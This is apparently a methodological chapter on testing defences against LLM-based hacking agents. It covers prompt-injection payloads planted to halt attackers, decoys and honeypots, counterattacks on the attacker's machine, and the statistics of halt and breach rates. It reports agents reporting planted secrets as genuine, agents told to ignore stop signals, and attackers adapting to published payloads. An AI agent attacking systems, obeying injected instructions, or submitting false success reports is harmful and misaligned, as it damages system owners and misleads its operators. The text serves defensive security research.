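The halt rate in a fixed-sequence test is an upper bound on how often the same payload would halt the same pairing in a real attack, because some agents will never read the payload. AutoGuard halted 82.8% of the default GPT-5.2 runs that reached it. If only 30% of such agents read the page in a real attack, AutoGuard would halt at most about 25% of all such agents (0.828 × 0.30).

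The bound holds only for an agent that encounters the payload once, in a similar place and with a similar history. A halt rate measured with the payload in a data file is weak evidence of the rate for the same text in a README, where an agent may be more likely to follow it. The bound also applies only to halting, so a payload that makes attacks fail without stopping the agent could prevent more harm than its halt rate suggests.

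A high rate justifies running a whole-attack test but can't replace it, because the rate in the field could be anywhere between zero and the bound. A low rate is more conclusive. When Gemma4 was told to ignore stop signals, the imitation system message halted about two runs in 550. Allowing for chance, the true rate is unlikely to be much above 1%, so a defender who wants to halt Gemma4 under those instructions can drop this payload without running any whole attacks.

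## Running whole attacks with and without the defence

In a whole-attack test, the tester gives the agent an objective on a test system and lets it choose its own path. The result depends on whether the agent finds the payload, how it reacts and whether it recovers, all of which the earlier tests left out. It also depends on the agent's skill, its time limit and any broken tools, and only control runs can separate these influences from the effect of the defence.

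### Setting up the runs

The first step is to isolate the attacker. Roh and colleagues ran ARTEX on an internal network whose only way out was a proxy that passed calls to the model's API. Before each arm (a set of runs under one condition), they checked that the agent could reach the target, could reach the API only through the proxy, and could not reach outside hosts, and that the system logged every blocked attempt. They repeated the check after adding the router for the defended runs, because a new component can open a new way out.

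The next step is to show that the target can be breached. Roh and colleagues prepared 20 applications themselves and required the grader to report no success at start-up and success after a known working exploit. This shows that each application can be breached, but not that the attack agent can breach it. Testing that requires running the agent without the defence. In such runs, ARTEX breached 15 of the 20 applications.

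Runs with and without the defence need the same budget. A time limit favours a defence that slows its replies, because the attacker gets fewer steps. Roh and colleagues' router delayed deceptive replies by two to four seconds, so an agent that waited for 200 of them one after another would lose about ten of its 20 minutes. They gave the defended runs five extra minutes, which covers about 100 such replies. A limit on tool calls avoids this bias, and Wang and colleagues gave every arm the same prompt, tools, stopping rule and budget of 200 calls. The tester should still record the time, since any claim about delay depends on it.

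Every run should also start from a fresh state. Ghifiardi began each session of his main study with a new copy of the target, a new conversation and new random credentials. Roh and colleagues used a shared installation of ARTEX, which returned records from other tasks in 31 of 59 control runs but in 116 of 117 defended runs, probably because the defended runs came later, when the installation held more records. The two arms therefore differed in the attacker's memory as well as in the defence. Rotating the order of the conditions, as Ghifiardi did, spreads such effects evenly and protects the comparison if a provider changes its model during the experiment.

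### Three arms

Most studies compare a defended system with an undefended one. That shows whether the defence is better than nothing, but the owner of the system could also spend the effort on ordinary hardening, such as removing a page that leaks a password. Three arms make it possible to tell the two apart:

- no defence, which shows how often the attacker succeeds
- ordinary hardening only
- the same hardening plus the defence under test.

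The difference between the first two arms is the effect of hardening, and the difference between the last two is what the defence adds.

For a defence that detects an attacker and then acts, the middle arm should use the same detection rules but only block the visitor. Roh and colleagues did not include such an arm. They acknowledge that they cannot say whether moving attackers to an isolated copy works better than returning errors, or how much their decoys add to a conventional web firewall.

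*AgentTrap* (2026) has no hardening arm either, but it compares the full defence with simpler versions of itself. Sixteen pairings attacked the same web application three times under each condition. These totals come from adding up the results for each pairing:

| Condition | Attacks that reached the real target |
|---|---|
| No defence | 46 of 48 |
| One fixed deceptive reply | 44 of 48 |
| Changing replies, counterattack after three interactions | 43 of 48 |
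| Changing replies, counterattack timed by the agent's behaviour | 38 of 48 |

The fixed reply accounts for two of the eight prevented breaches, although a difference of two could easily be chance. With only the first and last rows, a reader might credit all eight to the adaptive part of the system. The first row shows that almost every attack succeeded without a defence, so weak attackers cannot explain the failures in the other rows.

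### Hardening compared with deception

Ghifiardi's main study has all three arms. It grew out of his first study, in which the decoys failed. There, an agent running on a local model with 9.7 billion parameters attacked a mock service that held synthetic records. A debugging page leaked the service's real key, and the decoys, which included a backup file with a planted key, were elsewhere on the service. He ran one session with fixed decoys and one with decoys that supplied endless further leads. Both times, the agent ignored every decoy, read the real key and exported the records within six requests.

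In the only session without decoys, the agent also found the key, but it tried the wrong addresses until its three minutes ran out. This is more likely to have been a mistake by the agent than evidence that decoys help the attacker. One run per condition is not enough to distinguish such accidents from an effect of the defence.

Ghifiardi then moved the bait to where the leak had been and ran 60 sessions with a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model. Anyone who used the planted key lost access for 15 minutes.

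| Arm | Debugging page | Sessions with records exported | Sessions in which the attacker lost access |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardening | Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardening plus deception | Serves a planted key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the one session where the planted key did not expose the attacker, the agent read it but sent a different credential, which the service rejected.

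Ghifiardi concludes that hardening prevented the thefts and that deception added detection. This is correct for the leak he tested, but the experiment could hardly have shown anything else, because hardening removed the only planted weakness and left no thefts for deception to prevent. Owners use deception largely because they expect to have missed a weakness somewhere. Testing deception in that situation requires a target with two weaknesses, one that the hardening closes and one that stays open in every arm. If attackers then stole the records in 12 of 20 hardened runs, there would be 12 thefts that deception could have prevented.

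The agents in the main study also had an easy task, because their instructions named both the debugging page and the address for exporting records. The study therefore measures what an agent does on one synthetic target with a leak it already knows about, not whether it would find the leak or the bait by itself.

The detection result is useful in practice if the system can act on it. In a separate test on Google Cloud, an attacker who already held a valid key logged in to a decoy service. The gateway refused the attacker's next attempt to export data within 303 milliseconds of the start of that login. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests in the same test. This was a single observation, and the legitimate client sent only routine requests.

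Legitimate agents that run on a model are less predictable. In a later trial with six agents, the legitimate one used the planted key instead of its own and lost its access. In another trial, a legitimate agent running on a different model saw the bait and did not use it. Two trials are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate to compare with the 19 detections in 20, but they show that the legitimate traffic in a whole-attack test should include LLM agents, because a scripted client would never have picked up the planted key.

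### Comparing matched runs

The sessions in Ghifiardi's main study came in sets of three, one from each arm, with the same task and random seed (a number that controls a model's random choices). McNemar's test uses this matching to compare two arms at a time. It excludes pairs in which both runs had the same outcome and tests whether the remaining pairs favour one arm more than chance would explain.

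In the comparison between no defence and hardening plus deception, all 20 pairs had different outcomes, and in all 20 only the undefended run lost its records. If the protection made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The chance that all 20 would go the same way is

2 × 0.5^20 = 0.0000019

where the 2 allows for either direction. In the comparison between hardening with and without deception, no pair had different outcomes, so the test gives a p-value of 1. That is not evidence that deception has no preventive effect, because the test had nothing to work with. When two arms are both at zero, only other measures, such as detection, can separate them.

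Roh and colleagues' first experiment includes a pair that went the other way. Claude Opus 4.8 breached 26 of 40 applications without a defence and five of 40 with their basic defence. On 22 applications only the undefended run ended in a breach, and on one only the defended run did. With 23 differing pairs and at most one exception, the probability is

2 × (1 + 23) × 0.5^23 = 0.0000057

There is 1 way to have no exception, and there are 23 ways to have exactly one. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the drop. The experiment is still weaker evidence than this probability suggests, because Roh and colleagues had designed the defence using observations of the same attacker on the same applications.

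The test needs at least six differing pairs to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Five pairs in the same direction give a p-value of 0.0625, and six give 0.031. A small experiment can therefore miss a real effect even when every differing pair favours the defence.

A very small p-value also does not make a result more general. All 20 of Ghifiardi's pairs used one model against one target, so they show that the protection worked there but give no evidence about other targets. Roh and colleagues' pairs came from 40 applications with different flaws, so they support a broader claim even though their p-value is larger.

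### CHeaT on 11 machines

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues ran the best-known whole-attack test of planted payloads. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, had to break into 11 practice machines and obtain root privileges, which give full control of a machine. They attacked each machine three times without CHeaT and three times with ten of its payloads in place.

| Machine | Break-ins without CHeaT | Root obtained without CHeaT | Break-ins with CHeaT |
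|---|---|---|---|
| UbuntuX | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DGPro | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Shocker | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Corpnet | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Tr4c3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| VulBox | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Hackme | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| CornHub | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Imagery | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kermit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
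| GitGambit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| **Total** | **14 of 33** | **18 of 33** | **0 of 33** |

The "100% success rate" that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues report includes four machines that the agent never broke into even without CHeaT. On the other seven, break-ins fell from 14 in 21 runs to none in 21, and every machine had fewer break-ins with CHeaT. With each machine counted once, the same calculation as for matched pairs gives 2 × 0.5^7 = 0.016, so CHeaT probably prevented break-ins by this attacker.

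The agent could start the second stage of the attack without completing the first. It obtained root in all three undefended runs on CornHub, a machine it had never broken into, so someone must have given it access before the second stage. Without such help, at most 11 of the 33 undefended runs could have gone from the outside to root. CHeaT lists no successes in obtaining root on defended machines, but this is further evidence for the defence only if the agents in those runs received the same help. Otherwise, they had no chance to try. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues report that the first layer of defences stopped every defended run, which suggests that the agents never reached the second stage.

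A second test used HackingBuddy, which starts with a login on the machine and only tries to obtain root. It succeeded in nine of 33 runs without CHeaT, all on three easy machines, and in none of 33 with it. The nine successes came from a routine command that GPT-4o ran by default in this harness, and that happened to reveal the weakness on those machines. The output of that command is on CHeaT's shortlist of data points, so a single payload there could explain the whole difference, and the test adds little evidence about the other payloads.

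Neither test included a comparison in which the weaknesses were fixed instead, so the results do not show whether that would have worked as well. The results also come from a model released in 2024. Wang and colleagues later tried six common static tactics, including ones like CHeaT's, on six newer models. On average, the planted material affected the agent's behaviour in fewer than 20% of the first 20 steps. This measures influence rather than break-ins, and one well-timed influence might be enough to stop an attack. Still, the low figure is a reason to repeat the 11-machine test before relying on its result against current attackers.

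### What zero break-ins can show

A defence that stopped every attack in a test may still let some through later. The usual way to express this is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which is the highest true breach rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no breach in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. A two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so the upper limit is the value of p at which that chance is 2.5%:

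upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For CHeaT's 33 defended runs, this gives 1 − 0.025^(1/33) = 10.6%. However, 12 of those runs were on machines that the agent had never broken into even without the defence. Using only the other 21 runs raises the limit to 16.1%.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and three runs on the same machine are not. They have the same weakness, the same software and probably the same planted payloads. If the payloads on a machine stop the first attack, they will probably stop the next two as well, so the second and third runs add less information than a run on a new machine would. This is called clustering, and a correlation between runs on the same machine describes how strong it is:

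effective number of runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × correlation)

where m is the number of runs per machine. With a correlation of 0.5, CHeaT's 21 runs are worth 21 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 10.5 independent ones. At a correlation of 1, all three runs on a machine always have the same outcome, and only the number of machines counts.

| Basis of the calculation | Independent tests | Upper limit on the breach rate |
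|---|---|---|
| All defended runs | 33 | 10.6% |
| Runs on the seven machines the agent could breach | 21 | 16.1% |
| The same runs, with a correlation of 0.5 | 10.5 | 30% |
| The seven machines | 7 | 41% |

The true correlation is unknown. Given CHeaT's result, this attacker's breach rate on such machines could be anywhere from zero to an upper limit of between 16% and 41%, depending on the correlation. This is still an improvement on the 67% (14 of 21) in the control runs, but it is far from a guarantee of protection. An attacker who can try again after each failure will also succeed more often than the rate for a single run.

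The 67% is probably a little too high, because it comes from the same runs used to choose which machines counted as breachable. A machine with a true breach rate of 20% has about an even chance of showing no break-ins in three runs (0.8^3 = 51%), and is then left out of the calculation. If the agent breaks in at least once, the machine stays in with a measured rate of at least 33%. To avoid this bias, the tester can use one set of undefended runs to choose the machines and a fresh set as the controls.

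By the same formula, a tester needs 72 independent runs without a breach to claim a breach rate below 5%, and 368 to claim a rate below 1%. Because of clustering, adding machines is better than repeating runs on the same ones. If 60 defended runs produce no breach and the correlation between runs on the same machine is 0.5, the upper limit on the breach rate is 11.6% for three runs on each of 20 machines and 48% for 20 runs on each of three machines.

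Published limits are comparable only if they were calculated with the same method. Ghifiardi reports zero in 20 with an upper limit of 16.1%, using the Wilson interval, which is an approximation. Roh and colleagues also report zero in 20, but their upper limit is 16.8% because they used the exact interval.

Clustering affects comparisons between arms as well as single rates. For the fall from 46 to 38 successful attacks in *AgentTrap*, a standard test that treats all 96 runs as independent gives a p-value of about 0.03. But five of the eight prevented breaches came from two of the 16 pairings, both of which used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If each pairing is counted once, five had fewer successes, none had more and 11 did not change, which gives a p-value of 0.06. The evidence that the defence would help against a new pairing is therefore weaker than it would be if the 96 runs were independent.

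### Mantis and the case for easy targets

Pasquini and colleagues reduced the weak-attacker problem in their 2024 evaluation of Mantis by choosing very easy targets. They used three practice machines from the training site HackTheBox, each with a service that let visitors in without proper authentication. On such a machine, a decoy has to compete with a real weakness that the agent can find in a few steps. Most attacks succeed without the defence, so most failures with it are due to the defence.

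The attackers were three harnesses running on GPT-4o, two of which also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They knew only the machine's address, and they won if they retrieved a secret from it within 30 rounds. Mantis protected the machine with one decoy, either a file server or a web login page. It then tried to keep the agent in a tarpit or to induce it to compromise its own operator's machine. Each combination of attacker, machine and defence had ten runs. These totals come from the main results:

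| Harness | Breaches without Mantis | Breaches with Mantis |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPTAuto | 56 of 60 (93%) | 7 of 180 (4%) |
| AutoPenAgent | 53 of 60 (88%) | 2 of 180 (1%) |
| HackingBuddyGPT | 25 of 30 (83%) | 2 of 90 (2%) |
| All | 134 of 150 (89%) | 11 of 450 (2%) |

Pasquini and colleagues counted a run as a win for the defender only if the attacker failed and the tarpit or counterattack also worked. This happened in about 95% of runs. In a few runs neither side won.

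They also tested two harder machines. Their best agent failed all five undefended attacks on each, and with Mantis in place it pursued the decoy every time. Because the agent also failed without Mantis, these runs give no evidence that Mantis prevented a breach.

The low breach rate partly depends on when the runs ended. When the defender aimed to counterattack, runs averaged between four and eight rounds, so the tester apparently stopped them once the counterattack had worked. Stopping there makes sense if the defender really takes over the attacker's machine, but it doesn't show what the agent would have done with its remaining rounds, which matters to a defender who cannot legally hack back. The tarpit runs are better evidence because the defender had to hold the agent for all 30 rounds to win. Five of those 150 runs (3.3%) ended in a breach, so the defence still looks strong.

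Mantis combines a decoy service with injected instructions (the payload), and the results don't show how much each contributes. Testing the decoy without the payload would have helped separate the two. The failures suggest that the choice of service matters considerably. In the most common failure, an agent failed to exploit the web decoy, gave up and moved to the real service without reading the payload. The file server was easier to exploit and more reliable as a decoy.

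The 450 runs are strong evidence about these agents and targets, but weak evidence about a company network because they all took place on three similar machines. Agents also tended to encounter the same decoy before they touched anything specific to the machine, which makes the three machines even less like separate tests.

### How runs go wrong

An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence, commonly because the agent runs out of budget, and a count of breaches doesn't show why a run failed. The agents in Ghifiardi's main study had only eight requests per session, so a defence that diverted them for a few requests could have appeared to prevent a breach even though the target still had an open weakness. The tester should record why each run ended. It also helps to double the budget and repeat some of the runs that reached the limit. If many of them then end in a breach, the defence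 delays attacks but does not stop them.

Tool errors are another cause. In one of Ghifiardi's trials with several agents, the harness's own safety filter rejected 19 of one agent's 40 requests. HackingBuddy often failed on CHeaT's machines because GPT-4o's output did not match the format the harness expected. Such errors weaken the attacker in every arm. If they are more common in the defended arm, the tester can also mistake their effect for that of the defence, so the tester should compare error rates between the arms.

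A run meant to test the defence may not contain it. Before their final runs, Roh and colleagues discovered that a missing software module had silently removed the decoy pages from one set of plans. The attack would not have revealed this, because an agent that finds no decoys carries on. A short check from the attacker's side before each run can confirm that the payloads are present in the defended arm and absent from the control arm.

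Finally, the test can reveal its own conditions to the agent. Roh and colleagues took care to prevent this. They gave folders and tasks neutral names, blocked any visible path that contained a word such as "honeypot" or "decoy", and reshuffled the task numbers between arms. Two clues still got through:

- The names of the software containers distinguished the isolated copy from the real application, and ARTEX came across such a name in seven defended runs. This happened only after the router had moved it to the copy, and none of its reports suggests that it understood the clue.
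- Links to decoys in the basic defence carried a label that included the word "artex". The label appeared in the records of 40 of 58 runs.

A clue of this kind exists only in the defended arm, so the control runs cannot correct for it. It could make the defence look better if the agent becomes suspicious and gives up, or worse if the agent learns to avoid the decoys. The remedy is to search the transcripts for anything that appears only in the defended arm and is not part of the defence.

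People who help run an attack can also leak the condition. PentestGPT was built to work with a person who runs its commands and pastes the output back in, and two certified security testers supervised the runs on CHeaT's machines. Anyone who reads that output sees the payloads and so knows which arm the run belongs to, which could affect how they carry out an ambiguous instruction. Pasquini and colleagues removed the person from their version, PentestGPTAuto, by adding a module that turns the agent's suggestions into commands and runs them.

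## Finding out how a defence worked when no attack succeeds

Once breaches fall to zero, counting them no longer shows which of two defences is better, how near the attacker came to succeeding or why the attacks failed. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attacker running on GPT-5.4 breached three of 15 applications when they had no defence. It breached none when they had either the honeypot HoneyLLMd or AgentSnare, which builds a decoy environment around the agent. The two defences had the same breach count, but the attacker spent 20.1% of its tool calls on HoneyLLMd's decoy and 37.7% on AgentSnare's.

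Attacks may also fail for reasons that have little to do with the defence. Ghifiardi ran four trials with groups of agents, and the attackers stole no records in any of them. The defence cut off three of the five attackers in one trial, but in another it cut off none and the agents ran out of time. He could tell these cases apart because his system logged every use of the planted key, every loss of access and every refused request.

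In each run, a tester can also record where a working exploit took effect, what the attacker reported to its operator, how many dangerous requests reached the real system before detection, and how the defence classified harmless traffic. Roh and colleagues recorded all four in most of their tests of an isolated copy, which makes their study the fullest example so far.

### How the defence moves an attacker

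Two LLM agents plan the defence before any attack. The first reads the application's code and settings, probes a test copy, and lists up to ten parts that an attacker might exploit. The second designs decoy pages, fake endpoints and fake credentials to suit that application. Neither agent gets a description of the application's real flaw. Automatic checks then reject any plan that would change how the real application behaves. Planning cost about $2 per application.

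During an attack, a router made of ordinary code labels each visitor as normal, suspect or confirmed attacker. Everyone starts as normal. A visitor becomes suspect after sending a recognisable attack pattern or causing five "page not found" errors within 20 requests. The router confirms a visitor as an attacker if they use a fake credential, open a decoy or attack one of the listed parts. It then sends that request and all later ones to the copy, which has the same flaw as the real application but separate storage and a different secret.

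Roh and colleagues compared no defence, the basic defence described above, and an extended defence. The extended defence adds an LLM that places new decoys on the copy during the attack. It also adds three rules to the router, so that the router confirms a suspect who approaches a high-risk part without logging in, any suspect at the 20th request, and a visitor just before the real application would reveal its secret.

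### Changing the attacker, then the tasks

The three arms ran in three experiments, each further than the last from the conditions under which Roh and colleagues had designed the defence. The first used Claude Opus 4.8 against the 40 applications in CVE-Bench, a public benchmark built from real web flaws. Both the model and the applications had informed the design. The second experiment kept the applications but changed the attacker to ARTEX, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The third kept ARTEX and used 20 applications that had not informed the design.

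This order helps to locate a failure. If breaches had returned in the second experiment, the defence would probably have been fitted too closely to Opus 4.8. If they had returned only in the third, it would probably have been fitted too closely to the 40 applications. A tester who changes the model and the applications at the same time cannot tell which one caused the failure.

| Experiment | Arm | Real application breached | Exploit worked only on the copy | Planted secret reported as genuine |
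|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | None | 26 | – | – |
| | Basic | 5 | Not recorded | 0 |
| | Extended | 1 | Not recorded | 0 |
| 2: ARTEX, same 40 tasks | None | 20 | – | – |
| | Basic | 0 (31 valid runs) | 14 | 7 |
| | Extended | 0 (39 valid runs) | 21 | 14 |
| 3: ARTEX, 20 new tasks | None | 15 | – | – |
| | Basic | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| | Extended | 0 | 14 | 6 |

The protection carried over to a different attacker, ARTEX, and to new applications, but neither test was as demanding as it sounds. ARTEX was probably not a stronger attacker than Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 got through the basic defence five times, even though the defence was designed around it, while ARTEX never did. Opus 4.8 also breached more of the 40 applications when they had no defence. The new applications were not used to design the defence, but their flaws were made public between 2017 and 2023, so the model that planned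 the defence may have been trained on descriptions of those flaws.

The attacker, ARTEX's instructions and the planning agents' plans all changed between the first two experiments. Roh and colleagues have only totals for the first experiment, the only one in which the basic defence failed, so they have no router logs that could explain the failure.

*AgentTrap* tested three harnesses only on Claude models and the other five only on DeepSeek models. Its counterattack captured no API key from the three on Claude, and the paper attributes this to the models' reasoning, since they recognised the trap and refused. But the harness changed along with the model, so it may also have contributed. Running one of those three harnesses on DeepSeek would have shown whether it did.

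### Where the exploits worked

Zero breaches can have at least three explanations, which predict different results on the copy:

| Explanation | Breaches without the defence | Breaches with the defence | Exploits that work on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker was too weak | Few | None | Few |
| The defence made exploitation harder | Many | None | Few |
| The defence moved the attack | Many | None | Many |

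The ARTEX results fit the last row. Across the basic and extended defences, ARTEX had a working exploit on 61 of 120 tasks, and all 61 took effect on the copy. A tester who graded only the real applications would have seen the same zeros and might have concluded that ARTEX failed because the decoys confused it.

The router usually moved ARTEX's attack to the copy within half a minute, so in most of these runs ARTEX probably had no finished exploit by then. It developed the exploit afterwards, on the copy.

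The defences may have made exploitation somewhat harder. In the two experiments with ARTEX, 50 tasks had valid runs both without a defence and with the basic one. ARTEX produced a working exploit on 30 of them without the defence and on 25 with it. Eight tasks yielded an exploit only without the defence, and three only with it. Chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.23), but the data are compatible with anything from a rise of about 3 percentage points in the exploit rate to a fall of about 23. The longer time limit in the defended runs could also have hidden some loss in ARTEX's ability to exploit the tasks. In the comparison with the extended defence, ARTEX produced an exploit on 35 of 57 tasks without it and 34 with it.

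ARTEX does not act the same way every time, so one run per task cannot show what caused those 11 changes. The eight tasks on which it lost its exploit are weak evidence that the decoys interfered, because an agent that succeeds once may well fail on a second undefended attempt. A second set of control runs would have helped. If the two undefended runs also disagreed on about 11 of 50 tasks, there would be no sign that the decoys affected ARTEX's ability to find an exploit.

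Decoys that made exploitation harder would give the application's owner some protection even if the router missed the attacker. If the decoys only move the attack, the attacker leaves with an exploit that works on the real application, and protection depends on the router recognising the same attacker next time. The experiments didn't test whether the router could do this, because the attacker had its own entrance and the router treated everything that arrived there as one visitor.

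### How close the attacks came

Roh and colleagues measured how long the real application stayed exposed before confirmation and how often requests containing an attack pattern reached it during that time.

| Experiment and arm | Median requests before confirmation | Median seconds | Runs in which a dangerous request reached the real application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, basic | 6 | 26.9 | 2 of 31 |
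| 2, extended | 13 | 24.3 | 4 of 39 |
| 3, basic | 5 | 20.2 | 0 of 20 |
| 3, extended | 6 | 19.5 | 0 of 20 |

Dangerous requests got through in six of 110 valid runs, though no run ended in a breach. Counting only breaches would have missed these lapses. With only six cases, the chance of a breach after such a lapse could still be as high as 46%. There may also have been more than six, because if the count relies on the same attack patterns as the router, it misses any dangerous request that looks ordinary.

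In one extreme run that the medians don't reflect, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to an upload address that did not exist on the application. The router confirmed ARTEX as an attacker only when it opened a decoy 133 seconds into the attack. The requests did no harm because they never reached the flaw. The run also shows that time is a better measure than the number of requests when an agent sends many at once.

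The router logs also record what confirmed ARTEX as an attacker in the 51 valid runs with the basic defence: an attack on a listed part in 28, a fake endpoint in 15 and a decoy in eight. On CVE-Bench, the list included the part with the real flaw in only 22 of 39 plans. Fifteen CVE-Bench tasks had a valid run with the basic defence and had been breached by ARTEX without any defence. The list missed the flaw in six of these, and in all six ARTEX exposed itself elsewhere before reaching the flaw. An attacker that went straight to the flaw might have breached the real application, so the result of zero breaches depends partly on how widely ARTEX probes.

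### What the attacker reported

A false report misleads the operator who has to act on it, which is a separate effect from protecting the application. Most of ARTEX's 30 false reports came from a decoy alone, without any working exploit.

Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in its 80 defended runs. The comparison with ARTEX is loose because Roh and colleagues collected the values differently. Opus 4.8 wrote its chosen secret to a file. For ARTEX, a program took the first value of the right length from the findings, then the report, then the command output. It kept only one value per run, so it could miss a second planted secret. The count also leaves out another misleading result, the copy's own secret, which came from a working system but was worthless to the attacker. That secret appeared in ARTEX's records in 50 of the 117 recorded runs with a defence.

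AgentSnare measures something similar with a different design. A proxy in front of each application advertises a maintenance login, which leads to a decoy machine. When the agent looks at something that doesn't exist yet, such as a new file, a small LLM generates it, and ordinary software stores it so later commands give consistent results. The real application stays reachable throughout. Wang and colleagues compared AgentSnare with static planted text, HoneyLLMd and Cowrie (a honeypot that imitates a command line with prepared replies) on the same 60 combinations of attacker and application.

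| Defence | Tool calls spent on the decoy | Calls on the decoy after first entering it | Completion claims based on decoy evidence | Applications breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| Static planted text | – | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 19.9% | 85 of 294 (28.9%) | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 34.3% | 369 of 517 (71.4%) | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 57.2% | 648 of 724 (89.5%) | 0 of 60 |

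All three process measures rank the interactive defences in the same order as the breaches do, which supports using them when no attack succeeds. They are less reliable for a single attacker. With HoneyLLMd, 81.4% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims used decoy evidence, yet it breached seven of the 15 applications. With AgentSnare, 81.8% of MiniMax M3's claims did, and it breached none. MiniMax M3 had breached only two applications without a defence, so little can be inferred from the similar shares about how much protection the applications received against either attacker.

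The share of claims that used decoy evidence can also rise without any fall in genuine ones, because an agent can make many claims in a run. The number of claims that did not use decoy evidence is a better check. It fell from 209 with Cowrie to 148 with HoneyLLMd and 76 with AgentSnare, so the improvement here did not come only from extra false claims.

No attack succeeded against either AgentSnare or the isolated copy, but the two defences leave different risks. AgentSnare's decoy is an invented machine, so a claim based on it doesn't show that the agent could have exploited the real application. After the first visit to the decoy, 43% of calls went elsewhere, so the protection depends on the agent failing to find the flaw with the calls it has left, and more calls might lead to a breach. With the isolated copy, more time after confirmation gives the attacker no further access to the real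 application, as long as the router still recognises the attacker.

Contact with a decoy is weaker evidence than a false claim. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) planted traps in web security puzzles that honest agents had to solve by finding a hidden string. DeepSeek-V4 Flash visited a decoy in 57% of runs, but solved 87% of those and 85% of the rest, so the visits did it no visible harm. GPT-OSS 120B visited a decoy in 47% of runs and solved 28% of those, compared with 65% of the rest. It stayed for a median of about 14 steps, compared with four for DeepSeek. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that leaving a decoy quickly matters more than avoiding it. But some of the gap between GPT-OSS's solve rates may arise because runs that are going badly last longer, which gives the agent more chances to visit a decoy.

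### Comparing the basic and extended defences

The further measures are meant to separate defences that both reach zero. For the two versions of the isolated-copy defence, 51 ARTEX tasks had valid runs with each:

| Measure | Basic | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Real application breached | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit worked on the copy | 26 | 29 |
| Planted secret reported as genuine | 10 | 17 |
| Median time to confirmation | 22.4 s | 23.0 s |
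| Dangerous request reached the real application | 2 | 4 |

None of the differences is clear. The largest, in false reports, is 14 percentage points, and the data are compatible with a range from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 30. With twice as many tasks and the same pattern of results, the p-value would have been about 0.03 instead of 0.17. The extra measures can therefore rank two defences in principle, but doing so takes more runs than showing that breaches fell from 15 to zero.

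Even a clear difference would not have shown whether the added LLM was worth its cost of nearly $2 per attack, because the extended version also changed the router's rules. The LLM runs only after the router has moved the attacker, so it can affect what the attacker reports but has little chance to prevent a breach.

The stricter rules could harm ordinary visitors. The test crawler stayed normal in 115 of 117 runs and became suspect in the other two, both on an application with broken links. With the basic defence, a suspect who does nothing further stays on the real application. The extended router confirms any suspect at the 20th request, so a person browsing a site full of broken links could end up on the copy. The 20th-request rule confirmed ARTEX in nine of the 39 valid runs in the second experiment. One of the two suspect crawlers was in an extended run but was not confirmed, presumably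 because it stopped before its 20th request.

### The validity audit

After the ARTEX runs, Roh and colleagues searched the records for errors that their rules for invalid runs would not catch. The real application's secret did not appear in any of the 117 recorded runs with a defence, so no leak had escaped the grader. As part of checking the graders, they also triggered a forbidden outbound request on the copy, and only the copy's grader reported a success. Any claim that attacks moved to the copy needs this check, because a mix-up between the two graders could produce the same result.

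The audit corrected one run, a flood of 31,409 requests. The log had recorded the decoy visit after requests that arrived later, so the summary at first listed no reason for the confirmation. In another run, the copy's grader returned no verdict, and it is still unknown whether the exploit worked there.

ARTEX's shared memory was a larger problem for comparing the two defences. The extended defence had a small advantage in moving exploits, ahead on six tasks and behind on three. Excluding the tasks on which the memory returned notes about the same flaw nearly eliminated that advantage, leaving the extended defence ahead on three tasks and behind on two.

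The audit also found the two clues to the test condition. ARTEX saw the container names only on the copy, so they could not have changed which application it attacked first, but they could have influenced its report.

The label containing the word "artex" is harder to dismiss, because the extended arm did not have it. If the label made ARTEX distrust the decoys, it would explain part of the gap between 10 and 17 false reports. A first check would be to compare the 40 basic runs whose records contain the label with the other 18, although ARTEX may have come across fewer decoys in those 18.

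## Testing attackers that expect the defence

In the tests so far, most attackers knew little or nothing about the defence they faced. But anyone can download CHeaT and its payloads, so an attacker can warn the agent about them, train a filter on them or rehearse against a copy of the defence. The attacker also has an advantage because they can revise the agent between attempts, while the payloads stay where the defender put them.

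Ordinary honeypots already have this problem. *Rouxii* cites an internet-wide study that identified 7,605 honeypots of nine kinds by how they answered a single packet. Developers can remove a telltale sign once someone publishes it, but it stays visible on every honeypot whose owner doesn't install the new version. In that study, 27% of the honeypots had gone 31 months without an update.

### Levels of attacker knowledge

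To measure what knowledge is worth to an attacker, the tester changes only what the agent knows and keeps its model, targets and budget the same. Four levels cover most cases:

| Attacker | What it gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Its task only | PentestGPT on CHeaT's 11 machines |
| Warned | A statement that deception is possible | ARTEX in Roh and colleagues' tests, told to distrust convenient shortcuts |
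| Informed | A description of the kind of defence, with examples or known signs | Lee and colleagues' agent, told to ignore stop signals |
| Practised | Repeated encounters with the defence, and the chance to change between them | An operator who revises the agent after each failed attack |

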